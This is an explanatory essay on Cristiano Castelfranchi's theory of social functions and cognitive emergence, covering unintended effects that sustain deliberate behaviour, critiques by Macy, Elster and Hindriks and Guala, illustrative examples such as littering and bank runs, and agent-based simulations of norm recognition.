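# Cristiano Castelfranchi's theory of social functions and cognitive emergence

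## What problem does the theory of social functions address?

The theory of social functions, developed by the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (born in Rome in 1944), is an attempt to explain how people or artificial agents who act on their own intentions can also serve social ends that they neither intend nor understand. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Castelfranchi was a researcher at the Institute of Psychology of the Italian National Research Council in Rome from 1971 to 2001, and then directed the institute that succeeded it. He was an early figure in multi-agent systems, a field in which researchers build several programs with their own goals and let them interact in a shared environment. He also used such simulated societies to study human ones.

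Castelfranchi worked the theory out over about two decades. He and his colleague Rosaria Conte published an early version in 1992. In 1997 he gave an invited talk on social functions at a simulation workshop in Cortona, and in January 1998 he defended the idea in a short reply to the sociologist Michael Macy. His *Emergence and Cognition* (2004), a reprint of a 1998 conference paper, places unplanned cooperation and social functions within a larger programme for artificial intelligence. The main statement of the theory is "The theory of social functions", which appeared in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2001. In 2014 he restated the problem in an article on what counts as an explanation in the behavioural sciences.

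The problem itself goes back to Adam Smith. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith described merchants who invest at home for their own security and gain, and who raise the income of the whole country by doing so, as if an invisible hand had led them to an end they never had in mind. Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, finds three claims in this:

1. People have intentions and act on them.
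2. Their actions have an effect that they did not intend and are not aware of, because it is too distant or too complex.
3. That effect is still an end that they promote, and in some way it orients and controls what they do.

The theory of social functions tries to explain in what sense an effect that nobody intends can be an end of behaviour, and how people who plan their actions can work towards something that is in none of their plans. To call an effect an end is to say that the behaviour happens at least partly because of it. A woman who walks to work every day wears out her shoes, but it would be odd to say that she walks in order to wear them out. Getting to the office is an intended end, and it explains her walk because she has it in mind when she sets out. An unintended end is harder to understand because nobody has it in mind, and the effect comes only after the action it is supposed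 to explain. Castelfranchi also requires that the process directing behaviour towards such an end exploit people's intentions rather than merely run alongside them.

Smith may not have meant this much. Castelfranchi quotes him loosely, and the passage about the merchants also makes sense if the public benefit is only a by-product of private gain. In defence of the stronger reading, Castelfranchi argues that a social order has to last and, since it consists of people's actions, can maintain itself only by influencing them. This doesn't seem to follow, because an effect can recur simply because its causes do, and the merchants' desire for profit doesn't obviously need to be reinforced by a growing national income. One would have to show case by case that an effect feeds back on the behaviour that produces it. If there are such cases, though, they need explaining, and they are the ones the theory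 is about. The economist Friedrich Hayek called the emergence of unplanned order the core problem of all social science, though Castelfranchi disagrees with him about how good such order is. Castelfranchi prefers Smith's version because Smith speaks of an end.

The claim that the effect is unintended also has critics. Tieffenbach, in *Invisible-hand explanations*, argues that people in an invisible-hand process may well aim at the social outcome, provided they see it as the sum of their separate actions and not as something they do together. If she is right, Castelfranchi's problem arises in only some invisible-hand processes, though it would be no easier to solve.

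### Goals and functions

Castelfranchi thinks the problem is that scientists have two respectable ways of talking about purpose but have never worked out how they fit together.

One comes from cybernetics, the study of control. A thermostat compares the temperature of the room with a set-point and switches the boiler on or off when the two differ. A goal, in Castelfranchi's sense, works like the set-point. It is a state represented inside an agent, and the agent compares the world with it and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. He uses the word for desires, intentions, needs and ambitions. Engineers may have designed the heating system to save fuel, but saving fuel is not one of the system's goals in this sense, because nothing in the system represents it or checks whether it is happening.

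The other comes from evolutionary biology. Castelfranchi and Conte (1992), in *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, give the example of a grass bug whose colouring hides it from predators. The bug has that colouring because it kept earlier bugs alive long enough to breed, not because the bug is trying to hide. Hiding the bug is the function of the colouring, where a function is an effect that helps explain why its cause persists. A social function is likewise an unintended effect of people's behaviour that helps to reproduce the behaviour, and it can be good or bad for the people concerned.

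An effect can be useful without being a function. Suppose a lion roars to another lion, and a gazelle hears it and runs away. The roar may have saved the gazelle's life, but the escape of gazelles doesn't explain why lions roar. Castelfranchi and Conte point out that the gazelle gets the information by accident. The effect on the other lion is different, because the reactions of other lions are part of the reason lions roar.

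People also talk about the function of a part in a whole, such as the heart in the body or the family in society. Castelfranchi thinks such talk is legitimate but doesn't describe another kind of purpose, because it reduces to goals and functions. Either selection preserved the part because of what it contributes to the whole, or somebody designed the whole and gave the part a role in it, or both.

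Goals and functions coexist in a human being, who usually knows only about the goals. Castelfranchi's favourite example is eating. Animals eat because food supplies the body with proteins, carbohydrates and vitamins, but scientists discovered this only recently, and very few people eat in order to get these nutrients. They eat because they are hungry, for pleasure, or because it is one o'clock. Castelfranchi calls this kind of motive a cognitive mediator. The agent must have it in mind for the function to be served, but it need not represent the function.

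Because goals and functions are different, they can also conflict. People have sex while taking care not to conceive. A defence lawyer may privately want the court to convict her client, even though her role exists to protect him.

The lawyer is a good example of a conflict between goal and function, but not of the puzzle in Smith. Somebody designed the role of defence lawyer, the purpose is common knowledge, and the lawyer knows it as well as anyone. By Castelfranchi's own account, a role like hers can get its purpose from the goals of the people who set it up. His remark about consumers comes closer to what he needs. If we saw clearly how marketing creates our needs and manipulates us, he suggests, we could not play the part of consumers nearly so well. Here the function depends on our not understanding it, which is a much stranger situation than the lawyer's. (He offers no evidence for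 this, and plenty of people who understand advertising still go shopping.)

In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) still distinguishes the goals that regulate behavior from the functions that select it, and holds that we do not intend everything we pursue.

### Two views of agents

In 1992 most artificial intelligence researchers did not accommodate this combination of goals and functions in their work. Those who studied "emergent functionality", meaning useful behaviour that nobody had explicitly programmed, mostly wrote about very simple machines, such as Rodney Brooks's walking robot. Castelfranchi and Conte call such systems sub-cognitive. *Through the Minds of the Agents* (Castelfranchi 1998) defines a sub-cognitive agent as one without explicit beliefs or an internal representation of the purpose of its behaviour, such as a robot that merely reacts or a simple neural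 network. A cognitive agent has goals that regulate its actions, and it chooses among them based on its beliefs.

Agents with plans can also produce results they didn't plan. Castelfranchi and Conte think the field went wrong by overlooking this. Researchers had looked for emergence in simple machines because a robot without plans must owe its useful behaviour to something else. Castelfranchi and Conte object in particular to the AI researcher Luc Steels, who had set out two alternative models of intelligence, one for emergent behaviour and one for rational calculation.

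The rational model had grown into what Castelfranchi and Conte call the hypercognitive view. In such theories, an agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs and knows its own mind completely. It shares nearly all its factual knowledge with the other agents, and each knows what the others believe and want. Since everyone already understands the situation, the theorist has no reason to ask how social action developed out of anything simpler. Social relations count only if somebody represents them, and social action is reduced to communication, which means changing what others believe and want. This description combines features of several theories, and Castelfranchi and Conte admit that some logicians had already tried to soften the assumption of omniscience. They object that such theories leave out relations nobody represents. Two people can depend on each other without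 either of them knowing it, and the dependence is still real and affects what happens to them.

Castelfranchi and Conte illustrate the point with two vandals who have never met but arrive at an art gallery intending to destroy the same picture. While a guard is busy stopping one of them, the other tears the canvas. Each needed the other without knowing it, which they call accidental cooperation. If both had known that they needed each other, and each had wanted both of them to act, the cooperation would have been intentional, and a hypercognitive theory could have described it.

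In another version of the case, a third person owns other works by the same painter and wants their price to go up. She arranges the vandalism and gives each vandal a private reason to do their part. There is a plan again, but only she has it, and the vandals may not even know that she exists.

Castelfranchi and Conte use a market as an example of cooperation that arises through selection, without anyone planning it. Producers want to sell, so they try to make things people will buy. Consumers want useful things, so they don't buy the bad ones. The quality of goods rises, though neither side set out to raise it. Castelfranchi and Conte argue that this is not just a coincidence, because the result in turn selects the behaviour of both sides. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, offering a diagram of the market but no simulation or data. Still, the example shows what they think both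 views miss, which is that producers and consumers can act deliberately and cooperate without any of them having that cooperation in mind.

### Why habit is not enough

One appealing explanation is that society may shape what people do through their habits, which account for much of their behavior, but not through their considered choices. This would make functions much easier to explain, because a habit that brings good results gets stronger even if the person who has it doesn't understand why.

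Castelfranchi attributes a solution of this sort to the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who in 1982 defended functional explanation against the social theorist Jon Elster. As Castelfranchi reads him, the agent has a deliberating part and a part that runs on reactions, rules or associations. Unintended functions emerge from the unthinking part, and their effects reinforce only that part. Castelfranchi replies that this avoids the real issue. The division of labour, for example, arises from people's deliberate decisions about which trade to choose, what they can sell and what they would do better to buy, and not (only) from what they do without thinking.

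He makes the same complaint about the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who explained much of social life by habitus, the lasting dispositions that are formed by a person's past and shape how she perceives things and what she does. If people played their social roles only through habitus, Castelfranchi argues, anyone who stopped to think would step out of her role and be free. But a father who thinks hard about what to do for his children is still being a father while he thinks. Castelfranchi writes that people carry out their social functions through deliberate actions, but "they do so not deliberately."

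Castelfranchi's objection may be unfair to Bourdieu. Mead, writing in the *European Journal of Social Theory*, agrees that most interpreters take Bourdieu to be describing programmed action cut off from conscious thought. He grants that the theory has traces of this but argues that Bourdieu was trying to get away from it. If Mead is right, the objection applies to a common reading of Bourdieu but not necessarily to Bourdieu's own view, though the point about fathers holds either way.

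The same action can move back and forth between habit and decision, which is another reason to doubt that functions belong to habit alone. Castelfranchi describes a driver who, as a learner, had to decide to stop at a red light. With practice she stops automatically, but when an ambulance comes up behind her with its siren on, she has to decide again. If stopping at red lights has a social function, it would be odd for that function to depend on whether she was acting from habit or deciding.

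But the easy explanation no longer works once deliberate action is included. A deliberate action depends on what the agent believes and wants, so an effect can keep the action going only by influencing her beliefs and goals. If she notices the effect, likes it, and acts again to get it, the effect has become an ordinary intention, and there is no function left to explain. Castelfranchi, citing Elster, takes the real theoretical challenge to be explaining how results can reinforce planning agents' actions "without becoming simple intentions".

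## How can an action acquire a function that nobody intends?

Castelfranchi answers with a definition of function that he and Conte gave in 1992 and a model, published in 1998, of how that definition could apply to people who plan what they do.

Castelfranchi and Conte model their definition on natural selection. They start from something that recurs, where each occurrence produces the next through some mechanism of reproduction, as in successive generations of the grass bug. Some of the bug's features and behaviours have effects that it neither intends nor knows about. Such an effect becomes a function if it feeds back into the mechanism of reproduction and makes further bugs more likely, because those bugs will also have the feature or behaviour that caused the effect.

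The definition allows any mechanism of reproduction, which is convenient but leaves unclear how people's actions are reproduced. Bugs breed, but a decision to become a baker isn't reproduced that way, and Castelfranchi and Conte say only that "the selective pressure of social systems" plays the corresponding role.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Castelfranchi and Conte use cooperation to show where functions fit among other social relations. Two agents depend on each other for a result if each can perform one of two actions that together will eventually give both agents that result. The two vandals in the gallery are in this position. Accidental cooperation requires only that the agents depend on each other in this way and that both actions happen. Castelfranchi and Conte admit that this isn't really cooperation, but they treat it as the forerunner of other kinds of cooperation.

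Intentional cooperation also requires each agent to know about the dependence and to know that the other knows about it. Each then has a reason both to act and to want her partner to act.

When a third person plans the vandalism, only she needs this knowledge, and the cooperation is a goal that the vandals themselves do not have in mind. Castelfranchi and Conte think many organisations work like this, because whoever designed the jobs had the overall task in mind and the staff may not (though they often know part of the plan).

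In functional cooperation, natural or cultural selection takes the place of a planner. Nobody has the common goal in mind, except perhaps an observing scientist. On this account, producers and consumers in a market cooperate functionally when they raise the quality of goods without meaning to.

But the market example has a weakness. A producer who makes better kettles sells more of them, and her reward is the sale she intended, not the higher quality of goods in general. Perhaps shoppers who get used to good kettles stop putting up with bad ones, which forces the next producer to do better still. The general rise in quality would then help cause the behaviour that produces it. But Castelfranchi and Conte don't describe such a step, and without it the higher quality looks like a by-product.

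### The five-step model

In his 1998 reply to Macy, Castelfranchi said what could take the place of breeding in agents who plan. The effect acts on the beliefs and goals behind the action. His model has five steps:

1. An agent acts intentionally, on the basis of her beliefs and goals.
2. Her action has an effect that she does not know about, or at least does not intend.
3. The effect strengthens the beliefs or goals that led to the action.
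4. When similar circumstances bring up the same beliefs and goals, she is more likely to act in the same way, and so to produce the effect again.
5. The effect is no longer an accident. The behaviour now exists partly because of it, although she still doesn't intend it.

Step 2 is worded more loosely than the 1992 definition, which covered only effects unknown to the agent. The change matters because people are often aware of an effect without aiming at it.

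Step 3 is the hardest to explain, because a result has to strengthen a belief without the agent thinking about the result and drawing a conclusion. Castelfranchi returned to this problem in 2022 with the example of walking to the office. He assumes, without considering it, that the floor will hold him, and every successful walk makes the assumption a little firmer. Success also makes the same plan come to mind more easily and the goal seem more attainable. He compares this to Pascal's advice that people who want to believe something but can't reason themselves into it should act as if they already believed it.

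These examples make step 3 plausible, but they are mostly about actions that achieve what the agent wanted. They don't show an unintended effect doing the strengthening.

### A worked example: litter

Littering is a better example. Castelfranchi mentions it briefly in 1998, along with giving way at road crossings, as a behaviour that can spread through a population. It could spread when a visitor to a picnic site wants to get rid of her lunch wrapper, sees rubbish on the grass, concludes that people leave their rubbish there, and drops hers too. She doesn't want a dirty site and would probably prefer a clean one. But the next visitor will see her wrapper too, and it will support his belief that people leave their rubbish there, which he will act on.

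Some invented numbers make the loop easier to follow. Let the chance that a visitor leaves rubbish be 0.1, plus 0.6 times the share of visitors who left it the day before:

share today = 0.1 + 0.6 × share yesterday

If the site starts out clean, the share on the first day is 0.10. On the second day it is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16, and on the third it is 0.196. The increases get smaller, and the share approaches 0.25, where it stays because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. If somebody cleans the site every night, no visitor sees the previous day's rubbish, and the share stays at 0.10.

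With a hundred visitors a day, about 25 eventually leave rubbish at the uncleaned site each day, and 15 of those would not have done so if the site had always been clean. The existing rubbish partly explains why those 15 litter, but it couldn't sustain littering alone. If the 0.1, the share who litter even at a clean site, were zero, a share of 0.25 would fall to 0.15 the next day and 0.09 the day after, and eventually littering would stop. The loop amplifies something people already have other reasons to do. Castelfranchi's wording allows for this, since he says the behaviour exists "(also) thanks to its unintended effects".

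The example also shows why a function can be harmful. All the visitors, including those who litter, may be worse off at 0.25 than at 0.10, and the loop still works the same way. In Castelfranchi's theory, a dirty picnic site can be the function of littering. This sounds strange because we usually expect a function to be a benefit, but he holds that social order need not be cooperative or good. He counts as order even the systematic effects that the sociologist Robert Merton called dysfunctions.

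There is some evidence for a loop of this kind. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why do people litter?* (2021), the psychologist Robert Cialdini says that people litter more when they see litter and see others littering, and he advises cities to keep cleaning up. *The Power of a Bad Example* (2015) reports a field experiment in which cleaners came much less often to a randomly chosen part of a residential area for three months. It found evidence that people follow the bad example of litterers, but also that some residents began to clean up after themselves. Frequent cleaning can apparently encourage people to leave the job to the cleaners, which in the invented example would mean that nightly cleaning raises the 0.1. Cleaning would still reduce littering as long as the new figure stayed below 0.25.

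### Elster's demand for a mechanism

Elster objects to functional explanations in social science because the people who offer them seldom show how the effect brings about its own cause. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, calls this the problem of the empty black box. Biologists can say that hearts exist because they circulate blood, since natural selection connects circulating blood to the survival of creatures with hearts. Sociologists have said that religious rituals exist because they promote solidarity, but it isn't clear how this year's solidarity would produce next year's ritual. Economists can sometimes supply the missing link. If a firm's way of making decisions is good for profits, competition may keep that firm in business while others fail, and so preserve that way of making decisions.

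The picnic site shows why Elster is right to insist. There could be another site, next to a kiosk, where a quarter of visitors leave rubbish whatever they see on the grass. Over a long summer, both sites would have the same average amount of littering, and people at both would litter after seeing litter. But at the kiosk, the rubbish already there would not explain why people litter. Cleaning both sites every night would show the difference, because littering would fall to 0.10 at the picnic site and stay at 0.25 at the kiosk.

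Castelfranchi's best reply is that he accepts the demand. Step 3 commits him to a particular kind of mechanism that an investigator can look for. This is more than many functionalists have offered, but it's still only a reply in principle. For the division of labour, his favourite case of deliberate action with a social function, he would have to show which beliefs or goals the wider effects strengthen, and how.

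Pettit defends functional explanation differently, arguing that a function can explain why a pattern is resilient even if it doesn't explain how the pattern arose or why it has lasted so far. For example, villagers might have kept up a festival out of habit, but if people stopped coming, they would notice the loss of solidarity and revive the festival. This may well explain the festival's resilience, but it would not justify Castelfranchi's fifth step, because he claims that the behaviour already exists partly thanks to the effect.

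### Macy's objection: are beliefs and goals needed?

Macy's explanation of cooperation also uses feedback, but assumes much less about the agent's mind. He starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they expect to play many more times, each may cooperate for fear that the other will retaliate later. In *Social Order in Artificial Worlds*, Macy (1998) argues that everyday cooperation rarely involves such foresight. People stand in line, take turns and tell the truth without working out the consequences.

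Castelfranchi explains such behaviour by rules that connect a situation to an action. The results of following a rule change how likely a person is to follow it again and how likely it is to spread to other people. Nobody has to foresee these results. The person who follows the rule need not even gain from it, because a rule can spread by leading the people who follow it to help one another.

Castelfranchi agreed that consequences change behaviour in this way, whether or not anyone anticipated them, but he rejected the idea that the explanation can leave out the future. In his phrase, cooperation comes from "the reflex of the past in the mirror of the future". Experience changes what people believe and want, sometimes without their understanding how, and they then act on what they expect to happen. He granted that one could describe beliefs and goals as a very complex rule, but thought that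 one would still have to study what the rule contained.

Macy accepted most of this in his *Reply* (1998) and reversed the phrase, so that the future appears in the mirror of the past. He agreed that people can plan. But he suggested that where unintended consequences select a behaviour, the ends people had in mind may not matter, and may be stories they make up afterwards.

Macy would have a good case if circumstances never changed, because a rule such as "drop your wrapper if there is rubbish about" would then predict what visitors do at the picnic site as well as any account of their beliefs. But if a warden tells visitors that the wind blew the rubbish in from the road, a visitor who littered because she thought everyone did no longer has that reason, and she may take her wrapper home the same day. Someone with only the simple rule would still drop it.

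Goals can matter for the same reason. Castelfranchi distinguishes between helping somebody in exchange for a favour and helping because you both want the same result and need each other to get it. A trader and a partner may behave identically for years, but the trader has a reason to cheat when it is safe, whereas a partner who cheated would only damage her own project.

Macy could add conditions to his rules until they covered these cases, but the rules would then contain something very like beliefs and goals, which is roughly what Castelfranchi had said. That leaves them disagreeing about how much of everyday cooperation is thoughtless, and neither offered data on this in the exchange.

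### Does every self-reinforcing habit have a function?

The model may seem to attribute functions too readily. When a socially anxious man turns down an invitation, he feels relief, which makes him more likely to turn down the next one, though he tells himself that he is only tired. Castelfranchi attributes the persistence of neurotic avoidance partly to this kind of conditioning, in which a person expects relief without having it as a goal. His 2022 paper defines a function simply as an effect that feeds back on a behaviour and reinforces or selects it, so relief is apparently the function of the man's refusals.

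Castelfranchi could accept this. It is a real claim about what keeps the man at home, and it might be false. The definition also still rules out a great deal. Shoes wear out every day without their wear causing anyone to walk, and *For a science of layered mechanisms* adds that even a stable pattern is not functional unless a causal loop reproduces it. One could also reserve the term "social function" for loops that pass through other people. The visitor to the picnic site may never come back, but her wrapper affects what strangers believe. (The five steps, which follow a single agent, don't quite cover this. Castelfranchi does accept Macy's point that behaviours also spread from person to person.)

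A bank run is a harder case for Castelfranchi's theory. Depositors withdraw their money because they think the bank is weak. Their withdrawals weaken it, which strengthens the belief and leads to more withdrawals. While the run lasts, all five steps seem to hold. Castelfranchi describes behaviour as "goal-oriented" towards such effects even when they harm the people involved, but it would be very odd to say that the depositors' behaviour is directed at ruining the bank. It seems safer to say that the loop explains how an unintended effect can sustain a behaviour, and that calling the effect an end adds little to this explanation.

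### Must a function be beneficial?

In *The functions of institutions* (2019), the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala argue that institutions function to produce the benefits of cooperation, and that these benefits explain why institutions persist. They would not give harmful effects the same place that Castelfranchi does. Larue, who opposes their theory, calls it the clearest defence of a functionalist view of institutions.

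Guala and Hindriks (2020), in *Institutions and Functions*, understand an institution as a set of rules in equilibrium, so nobody can do better by breaking the rules while everyone else follows them. Their example is a crossroads where two drivers, Ann and Bob, keep meeting. When one driver goes and the other stops, the one who goes gets a payoff of 3 and the one who stops gets 2. If Ann always goes first, Bob's best response is to stop, so this unfair arrangement is an equilibrium. A traffic light that favours each driver half the time gives them an average of 2.5 each and avoids both crashes and pointless waiting.

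Hindriks and Guala take their test for functions from the philosopher Larry Wright. On Wright's view, a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does, and what it does is a consequence of its being there. The heart passes this test, since it is there because it circulates blood. Littering in the invented example also passes, since some of it happens because of the rubbish, and the rubbish is there because of the littering. Wright's test therefore doesn't exclude harmful functions. The restriction to benefits comes from a further claim, that institutions persist because of their benefits.

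The idea of an equilibrium is not enough to support that claim. When two people play the prisoner's dilemma once, mutual defection is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing alone, yet it is worse for both than mutual cooperation. Hindriks and Guala acknowledge that many arrangements are bad, and they answer that explanations of bad solutions are often consistent with their theory.

Hindriks and Guala's hardest case is gender norms that subordinate women. They suggest that even these may produce cooperative benefits, such as a higher income and more time for their children than couples would have with no gender norms. This comparison is weak, because almost any settled arrangement might be better than none. They address the injustice through a separate notion, teleological function, which refers to the values that an institution secures and by which people can judge and reform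 it. Castelfranchi doesn't need to find a benefit for everyone, because he can say that the norms last by shaping what people believe and want. He also thinks that spontaneous order systematically favours the powerful.

Hindriks and Guala agree with Castelfranchi that people need not have an institution's function in mind, since a professor may care only about prestige and a couple may marry for the tax benefits. But Hindriks and Guala don't require people to be unaware of the function either. Most drivers know what traffic lights are for, and in their view this doesn't affect the lights' function. On Castelfranchi's account, a driver who stops at a red light to keep traffic flowing has made that effect one of her own intentions.

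## What happens when agents represent the social order they produce?

A driver who learns what red lights do for traffic may adopt that effect as her own goal, be indifferent to it, or work out which junctions to avoid. So far, the theory offers little basis for predicting which she will do. Castelfranchi uses three terms to approach this question. In emergence, individual actions produce a collective pattern that nobody planned. In immergence, that pattern feeds back to change the minds and behaviour of the people who produce it. In cognitive emergence, people come to represent a social relation or structure that already affected them without their knowing it.

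Immergence doesn't require cognitive emergence. *For a science of layered mechanisms* allows the feedback to work through learning as well as understanding, and people can learn from the results of their actions without any picture of the whole. But Castelfranchi thinks understanding sets societies apart from other self-organising systems. Water molecules, for example, can't notice that they have formed a whirlpool. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert draws the same contrast with atoms and ants in *When does social simulation need cognitive models?*

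Gilbert calls the process second-order emergence. According to a symposium volume from AISB (2008), a British society for artificial intelligence research, it occurs when agents recognise things like clubs and institutions, where membership changes how others treat you. The volume's preface credits the word "immergence" to Castelfranchi's 1998 reply to Macy, whereas Dessalles, Ferber and Phan (2008), in *Emergence in Agent based Computational Social Science*, credit it to Gilbert. The reply describes the feedback but doesn't contain the word, though Castelfranchi used it elsewhere in 1998.

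### From dependence to bargaining

Castelfranchi's main example of cognitive emergence is dependence. One agent depends on another when she has a goal she can't reach alone and the other can do something that would help. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997), he describes how a structure of dependence arises without the participants being aware of it, and in turn affects their minds and behaviour.

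A farmer can depend on her neighbour without knowing it. Suppose her field gets its water through a ditch on his land, which he keeps clear because it drains his own meadow. One spring he lets the ditch silt up, her field dries out, and she discovers why. She now has a goal that she couldn't have had before, which is for him to clear the ditch. She may offer him hay for doing it, or dig a well so that she no longer needs him.

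As soon as the farmer asks, he learns what the water is worth to her. He could always have cut it off, but now he knows he can hold out for more hay. They have to bargain over what used to happen by itself, and she may well be worse off than when neither of them understood the situation.

This example casts doubt on Martin Neumann's view, in the AISB volume, that dependence networks are a "simple loop" in which the structure distributes bargaining power whether or not anyone is aware of it. The neighbour couldn't bargain with a power he didn't know he had. Castelfranchi's later remark that our social power consists of other people's goals and beliefs fits the case better, since much of the neighbour's power came with the discovery of a dependence that already existed.

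The farmer could also be wrong. If the water really came from a spring on her own land, she would be paying her neighbour for nothing, and the neighbour would have a reason to keep her from finding out. Her belief would have created a social relation between them instead of revealing one that already existed.

People can also represent only part of a structure. Neumann discusses EOS, a simulation of how social hierarchies might have formed in south-west Europe between 30,000 and 15,000 years ago. Its 32 to 50 agents look for resources, some of which take more than one agent to gather. An agent that finds one of these makes a plan and tries to recruit others. Successful recruiters gain prestige and become leaders, and a leader can bring a whole group into another agent's group, which creates a hierarchy. The followers record whom they follow, and this affects what they do next. But Neumann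 points out that they have no concept of leadership as a position that different individuals could fill at different times.

### How the whole acts on the individual

Even people who represent a collective pattern may not care about it. Drivers who hear a report of a traffic jam avoid it for their own convenience, not to relieve the congestion. Dancers in a ring, by contrast, care about the circle and adjust their steps to keep it. Buyers don't need to represent the market at all. Each sees only a price, which affects what they do and is affected by everyone else's buying and selling.

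The drivers show that feedback doesn't always preserve a pattern, because their knowledge of the jam changes it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 drivers can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and each route takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 100 cars on it. If 700 drivers take the bridge, they need 17 minutes, while the 300 in the tunnel need 13. A report of the jam could then have either of two results that nobody aimed at. If it moves 200 drivers to the tunnel, everyone crosses in 15 minutes. If it moves 600, the bridge takes 11 minutes and the tunnel takes 19, so the jam is now in the tunnel and is worse than before.

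Even the buyers must have some beliefs and goals, or there would be no market. Castelfranchi calls these cognitive mediators, like the hunger that makes people eat, and thinks social scientists should work out which ones each social phenomenon requires. Someone who witnesses a promise has to understand that one person has committed himself to another, but she needn't know how witnesses make promises in general more reliable. A shopkeeper who takes a banknote has to expect that other people will take it from her, but she doesn't need a theory of money.

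### Norms and functions

Some social phenomena require people to have beliefs about them. Castelfranchi's example is norms, which he thinks work only because people recognise them. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, define a normative belief as the belief that a certain behaviour is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for certain people in a certain situation. A man who joins the back of a queue because he saw others do so may look exactly like one who thinks he must, but on this view only the second is following a norm. Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì, in *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, go as far as to say that norms emerge because, and to the extent that, they immerge in agents' minds.

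Castelfranchi counts social functions among the phenomena that are "unintended and blind" and that presuppose some form of alienation. As support, he claims that consumers who saw through marketing would play their part badly.

Castelfranchi's five-step model requires only that people do not intend the effect, not that they are unaware of it. The 2014 article likewise says that functions persist without people necessarily knowing of them "or at least" intending them. A shopper may know that her purchases keep factories running, but this changes nothing as long as she buys a coat because she thinks her old one is shabby. It would be different if she learned that she thinks her coat shabby only because of an advertising campaign. She might then look at it again, stop believing it is shabby, and decide to wear it for another winter.

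The consumer example seems to support a narrower claim than Castelfranchi's. Awareness threatens a function when it undermines the belief or goal through which the effect sustains the behaviour. Awareness can also strengthen the behaviour. For example, a depositor who understands how bank runs work has more reason to withdraw her money early.

The same practice can also involve both a norm and a function. People in a queue recognise that they must wait their turn, but few think about what queuing does for a hospital or a shop. If those effects help to sustain the norm, it has a function that the people obeying it needn't know about.

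### Is unplanned order the best available?

If people can come to understand the order they produce, they might also improve it. Castelfranchi disagrees with Hayek on this point. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. No planner could collect it, but prices let people use it without anyone understanding the whole. Castelfranchi accepts that thought can't master all of social complexity, but he rejects the assumption, which he says often goes unstated, that understanding and deliberate planning could never achieve better results than spontaneous order. He attributes this assumption to Hayek's theory "or vulgate", which is a sensible qualification because one can doubt that planners know enough to improve an order without thinking that the order is the best possible.

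Castelfranchi also claims that spontaneous order systematically favours the powerful. He doesn't argue for this at any length in 2014, but his account of dependence suggests how it could happen. Suppose ten farmers need water from the same ditch, and its owner can buy hay from any of them. If one farmer refuses his terms, he can buy hay from the other nine, but she has nobody else to buy water from. The price of water will tend to rise, which benefits the owner even though no one designed the arrangement to do so.

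This isn't enough to show that the bias is systematic. Planning may be biased too, since the owner of the ditch may also sit on the water board.

The river crossing example partly supports both sides. An authority that sent exactly 200 drivers to the tunnel would cut the total travelling time from 15,800 minutes to 15,000, so planning can do better in principle. But the authority would have to know how many cars were on each route and how many drivers would obey, and Hayek thought planners usually don't know such things.

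### Making the invisible hand visible

Castelfranchi hopes that agent-based simulation can supply some of the missing knowledge. In *Making Visible "The Invisible Hand"*, he concedes that social planning was bound to fail because of its political and cognitive limits, but proposes that simulation could help people plan policies, monitor their effects and take part in decisions. He doesn't expect a purely technical solution, since people would still have to negotiate and decide.

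Castelfranchi also has a scientific argument for simulation. To explain a social function, a researcher has to follow what individuals believe and want, the collective effect of their actions, and how that effect influences their beliefs and goals. In a real society, all of these change together. In a simulation, the researcher can specify the agents' minds, run the society, and observe both the minds and the collective effect. She can also separate mechanisms that always occur together in nature, for example by building agents that imitate others but cannot recognise norms.

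Castelfranchi calls simulation the only approach that can deal with all these mechanisms in an integrated way. He worries that scientists with large datasets will settle for predicting behaviour without understanding it. His claim about simulation is probably too strong if it means that nothing else can reveal feedback, because a field experiment on litter can do that too. A simulation also shows only that a mechanism could produce a pattern, so researchers still have to find out whether it does.

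Gilbert gives an example where the agents' minds hardly matter. In Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, households move out of neighbourhoods where they are in a minority, but the model doesn't explain why they want to. They might want neighbours like themselves, or they might be escaping abuse. Schelling wanted to demonstrate the unintended consequences of their moves, and either motive would serve that purpose. Gilbert thinks a researcher can also leave out the individual level when nothing relevant changes there, but not when, for example, a party's campaign wins over a voter who then joins the party and helps to change its programme.

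Keith Sawyer objected in 2003 that researchers had so far worked with agents with very limited cognitive ability, which restricted the behaviour they could study. *Agent Cognitive Capabilities and Orders of Social Emergence* reports his criticism and notes that Castelfranchi had said something similar in 1998. Researchers could use very simple agents to simulate buyers who react to a price, but could hardly use them to simulate a farmer who discovers that she needs her neighbour and starts to bargain.

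With more elaborate agents, the modeller has to decide what to put in their minds. Many researchers use the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent forms intentions from what it believes and wants. Gilbert objects that this model comes from how people in contemporary Western culture ordinarily explain one another's behaviour, not from experiments. His objection is also relevant to the norm simulations built by Castelfranchi's colleagues, who based their design on extensions of that model.

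### Agents that recognise norms

Conte, Andrighetto, Campennì and their colleagues wanted to know whether a society of agents that can recognise norms behaves differently from one whose agents merely conform. They designed a norm-recognising agent called EMIL-A, and Cecconi and colleagues describe a version of it.

1. An agent hears somebody say that one must answer when asked, or that it is rude not to. It stores this as a candidate for a normative belief.
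2. It then pays attention to whether others do answer when asked.
3. If the share who comply passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief and enters long-term memory. If no further evidence arrives within a fixed time, the agent drops it.
4. The agent adopts the norm as a goal if it thinks that doing so will help it achieve one of its own goals.
5. It acts on the new goal unless something more important conflicts with it.

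Talk alone therefore never produces a normative belief. The agent must also see people comply.

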